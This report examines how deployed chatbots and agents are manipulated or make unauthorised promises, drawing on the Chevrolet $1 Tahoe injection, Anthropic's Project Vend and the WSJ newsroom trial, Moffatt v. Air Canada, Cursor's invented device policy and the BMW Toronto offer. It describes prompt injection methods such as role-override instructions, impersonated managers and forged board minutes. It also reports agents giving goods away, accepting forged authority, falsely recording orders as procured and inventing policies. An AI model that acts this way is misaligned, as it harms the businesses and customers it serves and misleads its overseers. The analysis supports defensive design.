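# How Robust Deployed Chatbots and Image Generators Are to Manipulation, and Whether Their Failures Will Last

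## How deployed systems work, how they fail, and what the dispute is about

Companies now offer the public generative AI models as customer-service chatbots, office assistants, and image and video generators. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same sort. Some of these products have failed publicly. Chatbots have agreed to absurd offers or promised unauthorised refunds, and image generators have produced pictures their makers meant to prevent. Some observers see these failures as signs of lasting limits in the technology, while others see them as faults of young products that look more common than they are because people share the strange cases.

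A deployed system is a generative model together with the instructions, data, filters and tools that a company has built around it for real users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Often one company, the developer, trains the model and another, the operator, runs a chatbot on top of it.

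### From the customer's message to the reply

A hypothetical shop sells garden tools and runs a chatbot on its website. The shop has written a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. It tells the model to answer questions about the shop's goods, offer no discounts, and accept returns within 30 days. A customer types that her shears broke after six weeks and asks for a refund. Before the model runs, ordinary software searches the shop's files for passages on returns and adds the best matches to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

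The software then joins all of this into a single text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the code for this step. The code gives each message a role (system, user or assistant) and adds special markers to show where each message starts and ends. The result is one sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols that a model handles as units. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

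The model writes its reply one token at a time. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the turn. This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers. The passage on returns affects the reply only by shifting these probabilities. Unless the shop has added a separate check, nothing in the loop compares the finished reply with the shop's actual policy.

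After its first round of training, a model only continues text, so developers have to train it further to answer questions. In the textbook's example, a model at this stage might follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. After further training on instructions paired with good responses, it gives the answer. Developers now routinely send the model a fixed system message followed by a changing user message. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in developers' code, 64% of the prompts have two messages, and 96% of those consist of a system message and then a user message.

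Developers also train models to give some instructions precedence over others. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the intended order as a chain of command. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, operators can give instructions within those rules, users can give instructions within what the operator allows, and defaults apply where there are no instructions. The shop's ban on discounts should therefore outrank a customer's request for one. But the model has learned this order from examples, and OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, goes further and argues that models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

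If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the chatbot becomes an agent, which is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending email, browsing or making payments. The model still runs in the same loop, but some of its output is now a request to a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the sequence of tokens. A wrong continuation can now move money as well as mislead.

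Companies use safeguards to prevent such outcomes. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop unwanted output or action, whether trained into the model or placed around it. Developers now tend to layer several across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, another can still work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update, calls this defence-in-depth.

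### How a prompt becomes a picture

Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains the model to remove it. The finished model can then start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Video generators of this type do the same with a sequence of frames. Other image generators are part of a chat model, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes for GPT-4o. Words the user didn't write can also guide the picture. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a thinking mode can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched image.

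Developers can filter material at three points. They can remove it from the training data so that the model never learns to depict it well, check the prompt and block the request before the model generates anything, and check the output. The *Sora 2 System Card*, which covers OpenAI's video generator, lists checks on prompts, on the frames of the finished video and on transcripts of its sound. Each check is usually a model that sorts material into allowed and forbidden, so it sometimes blocks acceptable material or misses forbidden material.

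### Four kinds of failure

It helps to sort failures by what sets them off. The examples are invented.

1. Manipulation by the user: a customer claims to be the shop's manager, and the chatbot confirms a price of one dollar for a lawnmower.
2. Manipulation through outside content: a supplier hides a line of text in its product page, and the chatbot, which reads the page to answer a question, steers the customer to that supplier's brand.
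3. Errors nobody provoked: a customer asks how long she has to return a rake, and the chatbot answers 90 days when the policy gives her 30.
4. Safeguards that misfire: a customer asks how to kill slugs, and a filter against violent content blocks the question.

Two terms cover most manipulation. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in a web page, email or file that the model reads. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content its developer has trained it to refuse. The one-dollar lawnmower case is a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because the customer got around the shop's instructions without asking for anything the developer had trained the model to refuse.

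Sources define prompt injection differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software weaknesses, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as separate techniques, but acknowledges that people often use the terms as synonyms. OWASP also counts accidents as direct injection, as when a user's input unintentionally triggers unwanted behaviour. These accidents fit better among the unprovoked errors, because nobody is trying to manipulate the system.

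An indirect injection usually harms a user who has done nothing unusual, so telling users to behave well doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which someone asks an agent to summarise unread email, one message contains planted instructions, and the agent forwards tax documents to a stranger.

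Two other terms describe errors that can occur without provocation. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. An unsupported commitment is a promise, price or policy that a chatbot states to a customer without the company's authorisation. The 90-day return period is both. The one-dollar lawnmower is also an unsupported commitment, but the customer had to make an effort to get the chatbot to offer it, so the outcome alone is not enough to tell whether an error was provoked.

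Misfiring safeguards get less attention than they should. In a version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them, and it marks a flat refusal as the wrong response. A safeguard can also distort the output without blocking the request. For example, an image generator might draw a medieval blacksmith with empty hands because a filter classified his hammer as a weapon. These errors trade off against resistance to manipulation. An operator can make a chatbot almost impossible to manipulate by having it refuse nearly everything, so a low rate of successful attacks means little without the rate of wrongly refused requests.

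### How testers describe attacks

Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In the simplest version, testers run a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the system responds, which is closer to what a determined person would do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes safety evaluations from jailbreak evaluations. A safety evaluation presents a hazardous request in plain form and records whether the response violates the standard. A jailbreak evaluation disguises the same request with an attack technique and records whether the system's behaviour gets worse. A system can do well on the plain request but badly on the disguised one.

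The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, has two easily confused meanings: the share of attempts that work, and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 2% rate per attempt would therefore have a rate of about 64% per scenario if the attacker made 50 attempts at each. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal, should do better than the formula suggests.

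### Two readings of the failures

Those who expect the failures to last point to how the systems work. A deployed system combines the company's text with text from strangers and continues the result, with only a learned tendency to follow the company's instructions. The possible inputs are practically unlimited, so each fix leaves other openings, and attackers adapt to fixes. People who hold this view also see consequences beyond embarrassing screenshots. The Decoder, an AI news site, argues that agents for banking or confidential documents will be hard to justify until someone fundamentally solves prompt injection.

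The opposing case is that models are improving and that companies can use ordinary business controls to limit what a deceived system can do. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI argues that smarter models fall less easily for crude planted instructions. It also compares these systems to a human customer-service worker. Some customers will certainly mislead the worker, so the employer caps the refunds that any one customer can receive. The opposing case also holds that publicity makes failures seem more common than they are, because one ridiculous reply can become news around the world while a million correct answers go unreported.

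The Decoder rejects the comparison with humans, arguing that people can learn to spot a swindle, whereas prompt injection is a technical flaw that the company has to fix. It argues that treating the two alike shifts responsibility to users. That is a fair objection about who should be responsible, but it doesn't affect the engineering point, because a cap on refunds works whether a person or a model issues them.

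### Lasting in principle and lasting in practice

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that some failures will remain, but they disagree about how much those failures should limit the use of these systems. OpenAI, which sells the agents in question, says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but it expects real-world risk to keep falling. David C also doubts that anyone will eliminate the problem, and advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

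A failure is lasting in principle if nobody can bring its rate to zero. It is lasting in practice if its rate stays high enough to limit what the system can safely be used for. A failure is transitional if better models and engineering reduce its rate to a level that no longer matters for the use in question.

Suppose the garden shop's chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a month, customers try to talk it into an undeserved refund in 500 of them, and 2% of those attempts work. If the payment software caps each refund at $40, the ten bad refunds cost the shop at most $400 a month, which it may well accept as a cost of doing business. Even if no future model ever got the 2% down to zero, the failure would last in principle but make little practical difference to the shop.

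If the same chatbot had access to customers' files, ten successful attacks a month would mean ten leaks of personal data, and no cap could make a leak small. For this use, the failure is lasting in practice as long as the rate stays near that level. Any verdict on whether failures will last therefore has to specify the use.

The refund example assumes that attempts stay rare. If word of the trick spread and attempts rose a hundredfold, the monthly loss would reach $40,000. A monthly cap on total refunds would limit the loss, but it would also turn away some customers who deserve their money. Conversely, a failure that is fixable in principle could last in practice if companies found the fix too slow or too expensive. OpenAI allows for something like this when it says that a maximally intelligent model should resist deception better than a human worker, but that using one is not always feasible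 or cost-effective.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The ideal evidence would be the rate of each kind of failure in live use, year by year, for a fixed set of uses. Outsiders rarely have it, and Bengio and colleagues note how little the public knows about how companies safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models. They also describe an evaluation gap, in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in real conditions. The dispute has to draw on several kinds of partial evidence instead:

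- Case reports and legal rulings can establish that a failure is possible and, once a court or tribunal has decided, who has to pay for it.
- Incident counts, audits and studies of news coverage bear on frequency, provided that someone knows how many interactions went well.
- Attack tests can prove that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would have worked.
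- Accuracy tests measure how often systems invent facts, break company rules or draw things wrongly when nobody is attacking them.
- Theoretical arguments can support the claim that a rate will never reach zero, though they seldom reveal how far above zero it will stay.
- Tests of system designs show how much harm remains possible when the model fails inside limits that other software enforces.
- The record of past predictions gives some indication of whose expectations about the next few years deserve weight.

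## Case reports of chatbots manipulated by their users

The most famous case took place in December 2023 on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California. The site had a chat window, supplied by the software firm Fullpath, that ran on ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *I'd Buy That for a Dollar* reported that Fullpath promised dealers that they only had to add a snippet of code to set it up. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers were using the product, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

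### A Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar

The trouble began when Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the site and wondered how general the chatbot was. He asked it to write some computer code, and it did. White posted screenshots, other people copied them to X, and many people came to the site to see what else the chatbot would do.

GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023) describes how Chris Bakke, a technology executive, manipulated a GM dealer's chatbot. Bakke first told the chatbot that its job was to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply with a jokey phrase declaring the offer legally binding. The chatbot accepted. He then said he needed a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, and had a budget of one dollar. The chatbot replied that they had a deal and added the phrase. The Tahoe's list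 price started at $58,195, according to VentureBeat.

This was a direct prompt injection. Bakke's instructions were more recent than Fullpath's and easy to carry out, so the chatbot was likely to continue by agreeing. When it said the offer was binding, it was repeating his own sentence. The press accounts don't reproduce the system prompt, so it is hard to say whether it mentioned prices. Fullpath said it had designed the chatbot to focus on car shoppers, but a limit on topics wouldn't have stopped Bakke, because the chatbot was meant to handle requests to buy a Chevrolet.

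Another user, Colin Fraser, got a less absurd but arguably more worrying result. The Decoder reports that he posed as a manager at the dealership and got the chatbot to lower the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300, with extras that included a luxury weekend at a resort. A filter for ridiculous prices would catch the one-dollar Tahoe but would probably miss a $1,333 discount, because it looks like one a salesperson might offer.

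Fullpath noticed because an automatic alert reported unusual traffic on the site. According to The Decoder, someone added a new guardrail, another user got around it by claiming to be a well-known executive, and the chat then went offline. Fullpath released an update to identify and ban pranksters, and pointed out that every chat carried a disclaimer that shoppers should verify information with the dealer. General Motors told GM Authority that dealers choose such tools independently. When Gizmodo's reporter tried another dealer's chatbot, in Massachusetts, it discussed Harry Potter and espionage and wrote him a poem before blocking him.

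The dealership did not sell Bakke a car. As far as the reports show, the chatbot could only write messages and pass on sales and service enquiries, so a person at the dealership would have had to complete any sale. Accounts of the ending differ. PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* says the dealership told Bakke he couldn't pay a dollar, while Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT error offers customer a Chevy for $1* says he closed the chat and declined the deal. Business Insider called the offer not legally binding, but that was a journalist's remark, not a ruling. The dealership lost the use of its chatbot for a while and faced some ridicule.

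The Autopian, a car website, couldn't reproduce the silly answers about a day later, because Fullpath, the chatbot's vendor, had largely locked the system down by then. The best confirmation comes from Fullpath itself, which had every reason to deny the story. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) conceded that users had got the chatbot to repeat a price of one dollar.

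Horwitz's figures deserve less trust. In The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath claimed that the chatbot had thwarted all of more than 3,000 hacking attempts. In his post, Horwitz counted hundreds of hacking attempts, all of which failed, and 3,000 attempts to get silly answers, of which 99% failed. If the second version is right, about 30 attempts worked. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often refused, but no outsider seems to have counted the attempts.

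The model was partly at fault because it followed a customer's instructions against the interests of the business it was serving. The deployment was also at fault, because Fullpath had given the public access to a general-purpose model, apparently with no software to check prices in its replies against the dealer's price list. The missing check did little damage only because the chatbot could not complete a sale.

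### Four cases with thinner evidence

DPD, a British parcel carrier, took its chatbot offline in January 2024 after it swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. One post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. PYMNTS, relying on the BBC, attributes the behaviour to an update but doesn't mention what Beauchamp typed. He may have asked for the swearing, in which case the model followed a user's instructions much as it had in Watsonville. Otherwise the error was unprovoked, and DPD should have tested the update better. The incident embarrassed DPD, but no financial loss has been reported. A simple filter on the output could have caught the swearing, though probably not the poem.

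In 2025 a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through asked the chain's automated voice system for 18,000 cups of water, and the story spread online. The customer needed no clever wording. Employees still had to fill the orders the system took, and they would not have filled this one. The system seems to have lacked a limit on quantities, which ordinary software can enforce however the model interprets a request. The incident is weak evidence about the model itself, since one strange order doesn't show how the system handled normal ones.

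Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got past the instructions of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to use it as a free general assistant rather than to get a bargain. Reddit users claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter to keep people on topic and that they had talked the assistant out of its role. Researchers at Lasso Security also found that it would answer almost any question. In one test, it refused to help find a basic item of clothing but listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

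Amazon paid for the extra computing, but Fast Company gives no amount and no reply from Amazon. Much of the story relies on Reddit users' accounts of their own exploits, which call for some caution because the same article describes similar viral posts about McDonald's and Chipotle as apparent fakes. If the claims about the keyword filter are right, the weakness was largely in the filter, because a list of words is a poor way to recognise a topic. The chemicals answer also suggests a weakness in the model, which should have refused regardless of what the filter did.

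The British discount of February 2026 would be the most serious of the four if it happened as described. The only evidence is the shop owner's Reddit post asking for legal advice, which Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relays without independent confirmation. He wrote that a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to give 25% off, negotiated it up to 80%, and then placed an order for more than £8,000. He said that when he tried to cancel, the customer refused, threatened to take him to the small claims court, and gave him three days to respond.

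The owner expected to lose thousands of pounds on materials alone if he honoured the order. The £8,000 may be the price before the discount, in which case the customer would pay about £1,600, or the price after it, in which case the goods would normally cost about £40,000. The newspaper doesn't report how the dispute ended, so the owner may have lost nothing.

Unlike Bakke, this customer apparently intended to buy at the price the chatbot offered. The chatbot also seems to have been able to do more than the one in Watsonville, since the owner wrote that it had created the offer as well as stating it. If it could issue a discount that the checkout accepted, the owner's worst mistake was not setting a maximum discount. The Air Canada ruling has some bearing on whether the customer could have legally enforced the price.

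### Project Vend

Much better evidence comes from a trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. With Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, it let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month, and a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the second. Anthropic also lent the shop to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, which described the experience in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

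Claudius was an agent with real influence over money. It chose the stock, set the prices on the checkout and bargained with customers over Slack, a workplace chat application. People did the physical work. The versions differed in ways that matter for the results:

| Version | Model | Control over purchases | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Agent chose stock; Andon Labs acted as wholesaler | Anthropic staff |
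| Anthropic, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Agent had to check with a person before buying | Anthropic staff in three cities |
| Newsroom, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A reporter approved each purchase | Nearly 70 journalists |
| Newsroom, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent could place single orders up to $80 | The same newsroom |

#### The first phase

Anthropic's staff immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on producing harmful substances, but it did poorly at protecting its profit margins. Staff persuaded it to issue many discount codes and used them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius called this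 an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Some of the shop's losses came from Claudius's own mistakes rather than manipulation. The shop's value fell most steeply after a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius priced below cost because it quoted prices without research. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had hallucinated.

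Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and thought better instructions, better tools and more capable models would fix many of the problems. This is an example of the view that such failures are temporary, and phase two partly tested it.

#### The second phase

For phase two, Anthropic brought in newer models and rewrote the instructions. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, and it could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering goods. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager whose job was to set targets and keep Claudius from giving too much away. Anthropic didn't train a model specifically for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

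Business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But these figures make the manager look better than it was. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop gave up all the revenue on both. Anthropic concluded that the manager may have been a hindrance, and noted that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because it ran on the same underlying model.

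Anthropic had more success when it instructed Claudius to follow a procedure for each new product request, using its research tools to check the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts.

It is unclear how much of this reflects resistance to manipulation. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, with no clear break between phases, and acknowledged that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Claudius may have given fewer discounts because it had become harder to persuade, or only because fewer people were asking.

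Other tricks by staff still worked. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius believed it, confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to step in. In another exchange, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The agents had improved at ordinary trade, but they still accepted claims about authority and legality that a cautious manager would have checked.

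#### The newsroom

At The Wall Street Journal, Claudius at first refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with it over several hours until it announced that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it dropped all prices to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

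A person had to approve each purchase in this version, so someone presumably approved the PlayStation. The reporter in charge was there to see what would happen, and human approval is a weak safeguard when the approver finds the manipulation entertaining.

After a week the newspaper switched to the newer model, with Seymour Cash in charge. For a while the agents rejected price cuts. Long then presented a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting, also forged, which suspended the manager's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour that this looked like fraud, and Seymour said one of the supposed board members should confirm the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the forged decision anyway, and everything became free again.

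The agents had recognised the forgery, at least in what they wrote, and had named the right check, but nothing forced them to complete it before the prices changed. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents lost track of goals and guardrails because their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. That fault in the model may well be the explanation, but a rule in the checkout software against prices below cost would have protected the shop however full the context window was. The $80 limit on single orders was a similar control, though it applied only to buying.

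Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also told the newspaper that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models ordinary Claude users get. The results may therefore overstate how easily users could manipulate a commercial product. They may also do so because 70 journalists were competing to ruin the shop, which is more pressure than most shops face.

#### A later agent

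A later trial suggests some progress. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes an Andon Labs agent called Vendo that was assigned to buy supplies for a conference held by the magazine Fortune. About 25 editors and reporters tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it lost track of several orders and recorded items as procured when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

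Vendo had a different task, and the letter asked for something the agent might have refused anyway, so comparing the rejected letter with the forged board minutes can't show that forgery no longer works. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said he doubted humans could do much better than the original vending machine, but he has a product to promote, and the article includes no accounts to support his claim.

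### What these cases can and cannot establish

The Watsonville case shows that a customer could talk a commercial chatbot into agreeing to an absurd price, and Project Vend shows that customers could talk an agent into giving away actual goods. In most of the detailed cases, the model gave in, but the size of the loss depended on what the operator had allowed it to do.

Most of these reports can't be used to estimate how often manipulation succeeds, because they give neither the number of attempts nor the number of ordinary conversations. Fullpath was an exception, claiming tens of thousands of shoppers a day across its dealers and 3,000 attempts to get silly answers, but those attempts came from a crowd attracted by a viral post. We can infer little from a 1% success rate among pranksters about how often the chatbot would fail with ordinary shoppers or a patient fraudster.

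Publicly reported cases probably include too many strange failures, such as a one-dollar car, and too few ordinary ones, such as a $1,333 discount. A customer who gets a plausible discount has good reason not to post about it, and the shop may never notice.

The cases also can't establish a trend. Soon after the Watsonville affair, The Autopian asked another dealer's chatbot for a one-dollar electric Blazer, and the chatbot refused. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes another failed attempt. These refusals don't prove that the problem had gone away in 2023, and the British owner's post, even if true, doesn't prove that chatbots were still as easy to fool in 2026.

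## Case reports and rulings on promises chatbots had no authority to make

A chatbot can make a promise its company never authorized even when the customer isn't trying to trick it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the dispute that followed led to the best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

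### Moffatt v. Air Canada

According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt's screenshot shows the airline's chatbot telling customers who had already travelled that they could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out such requests after travel.

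Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all sums in this case are Canadian) and later a return ticket for $845.38. An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

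Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though press accounts often attribute it to the airline. He answered that the chatbot is part of the website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

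Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which a customer has to prove in five steps:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found one in the ordinary relationship between a business and a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.
3. It made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
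4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The airline also referred to the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but this defence failed for lack of evidence because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that submitted its terms might do better with the same defence.

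Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or $812.02 in total. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, and on its own figures the damages should have been $670.88. Damages for misrepresentation are supposed to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Here, that probably meant not taking the last-minute trip at all. But the award gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described, so it looks much like enforcement of a promise, although Rivers never held that there was one.

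The decision is a weak basis for general rules. Business Law Today, a publication of the American Bar Association, calls it a helpful reminder of companies' liability but points out that it is not a court decision. Hedley thought its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars. The airline had also defended itself badly. Brent Arnold, a lawyer, told CTV News in *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* that he had never seen anyone make the airline's main argument before.

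### Was it generative AI?

Air Canada's chatbot probably did not use generative AI. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an Air Canada spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*, in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about the technology, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, says the decision leaves it unclear.

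Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. Ars Technica recalled that the airline's chief information officer had described it in March 2023 as an AI "experiment", which is some evidence that it did. But long before language models, companies used the word AI for software that classifies a customer's question and returns an answer that an employee wrote in advance. If the chatbot was of that kind, somebody may have written the 90-day answer wrongly or failed to update it.

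Even so, commentators keep citing Moffatt's case as an example of a model inventing a policy. The law firm Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* describes it that way, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) uses it to illustrate confabulation, in which a system that lacks an answer makes up a plausible one. The error was probably clerical rather than a failure of generative AI, and the case can't support any claim about how often language models invent policies or whether newer ones do it less.

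The case is still useful evidence about who pays, because Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. But a court could decide two of the five steps differently for a language model. Employees can read all of a scripted chatbot's answers in advance, but nobody can read every answer a language model might give, so a court would have to decide how much testing amounts to reasonable care. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, also asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system when you know such systems can be unreliable.

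### Invented policies, wrong law and wrong prices

A clearer example of an invented policy comes from Cursor, an AI tool for writing computer code. In April 2025, some users found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI bot signing itself "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. As the story spread on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, some customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly, confirmed that customers could use several machines, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

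This error is better evidence than most viral screenshots because nobody had provoked it and the company confirmed that it happened. It also deprived customers of something they were entitled to, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had offered too much. A model with no information about a login fault may well give an explanation that software companies often give, such as a limit on devices.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to advise business owners. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with warnings for almost two more years, until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would shut it down as a way to save money.

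A shop owner who followed the chatbot's advice on cash could still have faced a fine, because an official chatbot can't change the law by misstating it. American courts also seldom hold a government to mistaken advice from its employees. The city therefore risked little by leaving the errors in place, which may help explain why the chatbot lasted so long.

In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its shopping assistant, Olive, had claimed to have an angry mother. Roche (2026), in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses*, reported that Woolworths was adjusting the assistant, about a month after expanding it with Google's Gemini technology. The timing doesn't establish whether a model invented the mother or whether older scripted replies played a part, though it gives clear reason to suspect Gemini.

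Olive's remarks about its mother did shoppers no financial harm, but it also got prices wrong. A University of Sydney commentary (2026) treats the pricing errors as more than a glitch because many shoppers plan household budgets around what Woolworths tells them.

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, had to tighten the safeguards on its assistant after the assistant gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord. According to Inside Retail (2026), customers in Queensland cannot legally do that work without a licence. The instructions may have been technically correct, but they didn't account for the local law. This is an easy mistake to make when most of the material on a topic comes from places where the rule doesn't apply.

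### The BMW offer

The June 2026 reports on BMW Toronto all rely on the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes how Zack Giacomelli, who owned a 2021 BMW X3 with expensive problems, asked whether the dealership would buy it back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. According to Carscoops, another car website, Quinn never identified itself as AI.

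Giacomelli asked for more. Jalopnik gives his counteroffer as $28,500, while The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives $28,000. Quinn replied that the figure sounded reasonable, said the team would consider it, and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Soon after, a salesperson phoned to say Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was a mistake. The dealership valued the car at about $20,000.

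The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. Scott Shadbolt, the sales manager, said that an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealership's offer. He added that the company had never programmed Quinn to negotiate, only to pass on offers that people had made.

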